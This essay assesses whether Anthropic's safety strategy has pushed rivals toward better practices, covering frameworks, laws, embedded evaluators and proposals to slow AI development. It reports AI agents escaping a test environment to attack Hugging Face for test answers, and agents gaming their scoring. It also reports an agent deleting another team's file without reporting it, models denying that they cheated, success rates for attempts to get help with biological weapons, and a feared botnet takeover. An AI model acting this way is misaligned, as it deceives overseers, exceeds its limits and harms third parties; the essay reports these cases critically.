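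There is weaker evidence that Anthropic led its rivals to accept the burden of running such filters. OpenAI does now run similar ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship, tested without the separate biological classifiers, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. Every version with the full safeguards refused, and OpenAI fixed the underlying model after hearing of the problem. But in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini already described an automated monitor that could block dangerous biology answers. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's first paper on its filters, which had come out that winter. It may also have acted because its models were becoming good at biology at about the same time as Anthropic's, and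 its own framework called for safeguards when they did.

Amazon's framework describes automated checks on its models' inputs and outputs, and Cohere's mentions custom classifiers, but neither description shows how well the filters resist someone determined to misuse the model. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, has some protection. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores don't show whether a separate filter or the model's own training blocked the other attempts.

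### What the laws took

California's SB 53 made frontier safety frameworks mandatory for large developers, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and reviews all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. Anthropic's RSP covers most of the same topics. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework.

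Complying took little extra work for a company that already had a framework, and its large competitors had to comply too. Under SB 53, unlike under a voluntary policy, a company can break the law by ignoring its own plan. But the company still decides what to put in the plan, and the state does not require it to promise a pause. Cautious lawyers therefore have reason to prefer vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it does not have to include every ambition from the RSP in a document written for regulators.

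The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes closer to requiring a pause. Signatories must keep the largest risks from their models "acceptable" and go ahead with a model only if they judge that its risks meet that standard, but they define "acceptable" themselves. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This resembles the promise to define tests in advance that Anthropic had dropped a few months before the EU finished the Code.

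Williams and Freund call company frameworks a foundation for all three measures. In the EU, these frameworks can only have influenced the details of the AI Act, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before Anthropic had any such policy. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care a great deal about feasibility, but that no government has come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause. If he is right, legislators adopted the publishing requirement because companies had shown that it was feasible, and no company had shown that a long pause was.

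### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models, but he did not give them the power to stop a release.

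Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* in October. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over what they publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

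OpenAI brought in more organisations, while Anthropic appears to have given METR broader access and kept less control over when METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR. Even the right to redact can matter a great deal, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. For both companies, outside evaluation mainly takes staff time and risks leaks or an embarrassing report, which is a far smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

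OpenAI's announcement came only about two months after Amodei's essay, which fits the race to the top, but both companies were also reacting to the same event. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for proposing a slower pace. OpenAI had at least as much reason to invite outsiders in, and METR had already published an investigation of the incident in August.

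The White House was also pressing for similar steps. Amodei wrote in his November essay that its Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated them across the industry. Anthropic's example may have affected the terms, because OpenAI would have looked worse if it had offered its evaluators much less than a competitor had just promised. But after a public failure and a request from the government, OpenAI might well have accepted embedded evaluators without Anthropic's example.

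### Do the models behave better?

Companies can publish similar policies and still run very different systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared the misuse safeguards on models from four companies that had all published safety frameworks. It found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

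Gray Swan's tests of cheating, published in December 2026, show an even wider spread. Here, an agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

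GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gray Swan compared models at one time, so its figures don't show whether OpenAI improved in response to anything Anthropic did. Two of Google's models are also more than 50 percentage points apart, although Google has one safety framework. The results therefore can't support the conclusion that one rival matched Anthropic and overtook it while others ignored the norm.

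The companies' ranking also depends on the test. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit to cheating when asked. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gave cheating rates of 7.8% and 9.1% for Anthropic's two models and between 11.4% and 14.1% for OpenAI's three. These results are for older models doing different work, so they don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they make it hard to say which company leads.

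Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating. A customer who pays for an agent to fix a program does not want it to alter the test so that the broken program passes. OpenAI would have wanted to solve that problem even if Anthropic had never existed.

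## Does competing at the frontier undo the gain, and can voluntary norms be enough?

Anthropic's influence on its rivals counts in its favour only if it outweighs the danger the company adds by building frontier models itself. Amodei accepts this test, writing in November 2026 that Anthropic aims to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

Suppose a world without Anthropic would face a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. If better practices across the industry cut that chance by a fifth, it falls to 8%. If a faster race then raises it by a quarter, because everyone has less time to prepare, it returns to 10%, and the better practices would have produced no net reduction in risk.

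Nobody can measure either effect, because we can't observe what would have happened if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic's investors might have funded another developer, and its researchers might have made OpenAI faster, more careful or both. The gains are also easier to see than the losses, because anyone can count safety frameworks today, but lost preparation time will matter only when much more powerful systems arrive. And Anthropic keeps some of the best evidence secret, including much of what METR learned about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

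### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that Anthropic can, to some extent, get its rivals to improve their safety practices without being in the lead, so it has to show that the extra influence it gets from leading is worth the extra speed.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei told Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. The clearest case of possible copying doesn't fit this claim well, because OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, when Anthropic was still the smallest of the frontier developers. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, then Anthropic influenced it without leading the field.

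Anthropic's position has changed a great deal since it held back the first Claude in 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race. Perrigo wrote that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. By September 2026, the company was "beating OpenAI at its own game", as Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. Within a week it announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. So very capable AI would probably have arrived at almost the same time even if Anthropic had released nothing that year. But OpenAI might have moved more slowly over the years without such a close competitor.

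Anthropic delayed a release in 2022 because it thought the release might start a race. ChatGPT appeared about three months later, so the delay gained very little time, which supports Anthropic's later view that one company can't slow the race alone. But its reason for delaying makes it hard to argue now that its much more powerful releases don't affect the race.

Calvin listed other signs of acceleration: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a report that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't answer critics of competing at the frontier, who object to this ordinary business itself.

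Some critics in the AI safety movement think the damage began before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on them. In 2020, members of this group published research on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and with the data and computing power used to train it. The critics argue that this work drew other companies into building ever-larger models, and that ChatGPT might otherwise have arrived years later. They reject the defence that another company would soon have done the same, pointing out that Google had invented the underlying technology but did not treat it as urgent until ChatGPT appeared.

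The founders' actions at OpenAI are relevant because the argument used to defend them is now also used to defend Anthropic's own place at the frontier, though those actions are not strictly a downside of Anthropic's strategy.

### The staff who left

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve itself.

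Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He quoted Coxon's description of an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Bengio wants these researchers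 to work elsewhere, for instance at his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

If many people followed his advice, they would weaken the channel in which Amodei has most confidence. Rivals have a reason to match Anthropic's practices when they lose good engineers to it. An engineer who refuses to work at any frontier company gives them no such reason, because a better safety team wouldn't win that engineer over. Mass departures might press the companies to slow down, but only if their leaders believed that doing so would bring people back. The remaining staff would probably be less worried about the risks and less likely to object.

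Some departures could strengthen outside checks. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

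### Would others have built it anyway?

Anthropic's main reply is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not the company takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Benton heard a similar argument from safety researchers at AI companies, who feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has applied the argument to countries, saying that America can't pause because China won't.

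This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic could have prevented powerful AI by staying out, but not to the charge that Anthropic made it arrive sooner. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. By his reasoning, Anthropic would have done serious harm if it had brought that point forward by a year.

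The harm from any acceleration Anthropic caused would depend on when it happened. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, the time lost in those years was less valuable, although governments could have used it to write laws and companies to improve their security. But he also says that today's models are extremely useful for safety research, and that AI has begun to speed up its own development. So lost time matters most now, when Anthropic is at or near the frontier.

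The reply is also partly circular. Bengio points out that each American company claims it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. Each can truthfully say that the others won't stop, partly because the others are saying the same thing. Anthropic may still be right that quitting alone would achieve little. But if its example only leads the others to race more carefully, each company can still cite the others as a reason to continue.

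Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological filters, the delayed release of its model Mythos, support for California's SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks the company sometimes had to make these choices for other reasons. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. But most of the items restrict who uses its models and how, and do little to slow development of the next one.

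### The companies that don't follow

Even if Anthropic makes AI safer on balance, the result may not be safe enough. Voluntary norms can press companies to behave better, but they can't guarantee that no company behaves recklessly. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and other companies missed the deadline they had promised governments.

Raising the average standard offers limited protection, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack can start with one careless company's model and hurt people everywhere, not only that company's customers. A company that doesn't care about its reputation, or has no trouble recruiting, can also ignore most of the incentives that Anthropic relies on.

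Amodei accepts this point. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his November essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Is Anthropic's own standard high enough?

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". He thinks the strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they can't, a rival that copies everything Anthropic does will still build something dangerous, and Anthropic will have encouraged the rival to go faster.

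In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

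The review was fairly short and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report because METR did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing. Letting such criticism appear is a practice worth copying.

The findings still support Mowshowitz's view on the level of the standard. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, its developer loses that protection by making the next model more capable. A competitor with the same safeguards would have the same problem. The review can't show whether better monitoring and more careful training would solve it, or whether, as Mowshowitz suspects, the problem is well beyond what Anthropic's approach can handle.

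### Amodei's turn to government

Amodei asked for increasing government involvement during 2026. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. In September, he added that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He was worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

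He called his proposal "pacing". Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic committed to this one alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that parts of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
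3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The other leading companies endorsed a slower pace almost immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs took that position within nine hours. But the endorsements required almost nothing of them and did not commit any of them to a particular delay.

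Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied to Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also said that safety was the companies' responsibility.

Each company could have slowed down by itself, but a joint slowdown is harder to arrange. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about these rules discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. The article quotes one leading developer, which said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Benton also thinks companies need legal protection. He thinks political will is needed too, but doubts it will appear while the public can't see what is happening inside the companies.

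On 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. He still considers a general pause unachievable and undesirable.

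Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that the company was also running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic will accept while its competitors are free to continue.

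Amodei says, with some justification, that his theory of change "remains the same". Anthropic hoped from the start that its voluntary policies would eventually inspire regulation, so a proposed law can be seen as the last step of the plan. But in the original plan, a company would first show that a practice was workable, and legislators would then require it of everyone, which is roughly how safety frameworks became law in California. No company has shown that it can wait 60 to 90 days between models and stay competitive, and Amodei is asking for a law because competition makes it so hard for a company to choose to wait. He has therefore conceded that, for the pace of development, companies' example and "market-like forces" are not enough.

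### The leaked bill and the charge of regulatory capture

If the strategy depends on law, Anthropic's requests to legislators matter as much as its own behavior. In October, between the two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill under discussion. Calvin objected that the draft seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. It would also have overridden some state laws.

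Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Calvin thought some of the wording seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI. Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on state law, and Amodei told Calvin the company could have handled the matter better.

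Amodei's November essay is closer to what the critics wanted. In it, he says that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. He published it about six weeks after the leak, so the criticism may have influenced him. But the rewritten draft will be a better guide to what Anthropic is prepared to accept, because legislators will vote on the text of a bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He gave the example of OpenAI, which he said had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

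Sacks makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wants too much regulation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses with many small custom models can't. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, which gives people a reason to be suspicious.

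Amodei has denied the charge since at least 2024. He says Anthropic tries to support rules that burden frontier companies more than their smaller competitors, and that SB 53 exempts companies below a certain size. He also wants pacing to restrain the most capable models while others catch up.

Whether Sacks is right depends on which rule he means. Compulsory audits would favour Anthropic unless the law exempted small developers. A 60- to 90-day wait would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their challengers time to catch up. The leaked draft is better evidence of self-interest than the essay Sacks attacked, because the draft would have protected Anthropic from some state laws and made it hard for the federal government to stop a release.
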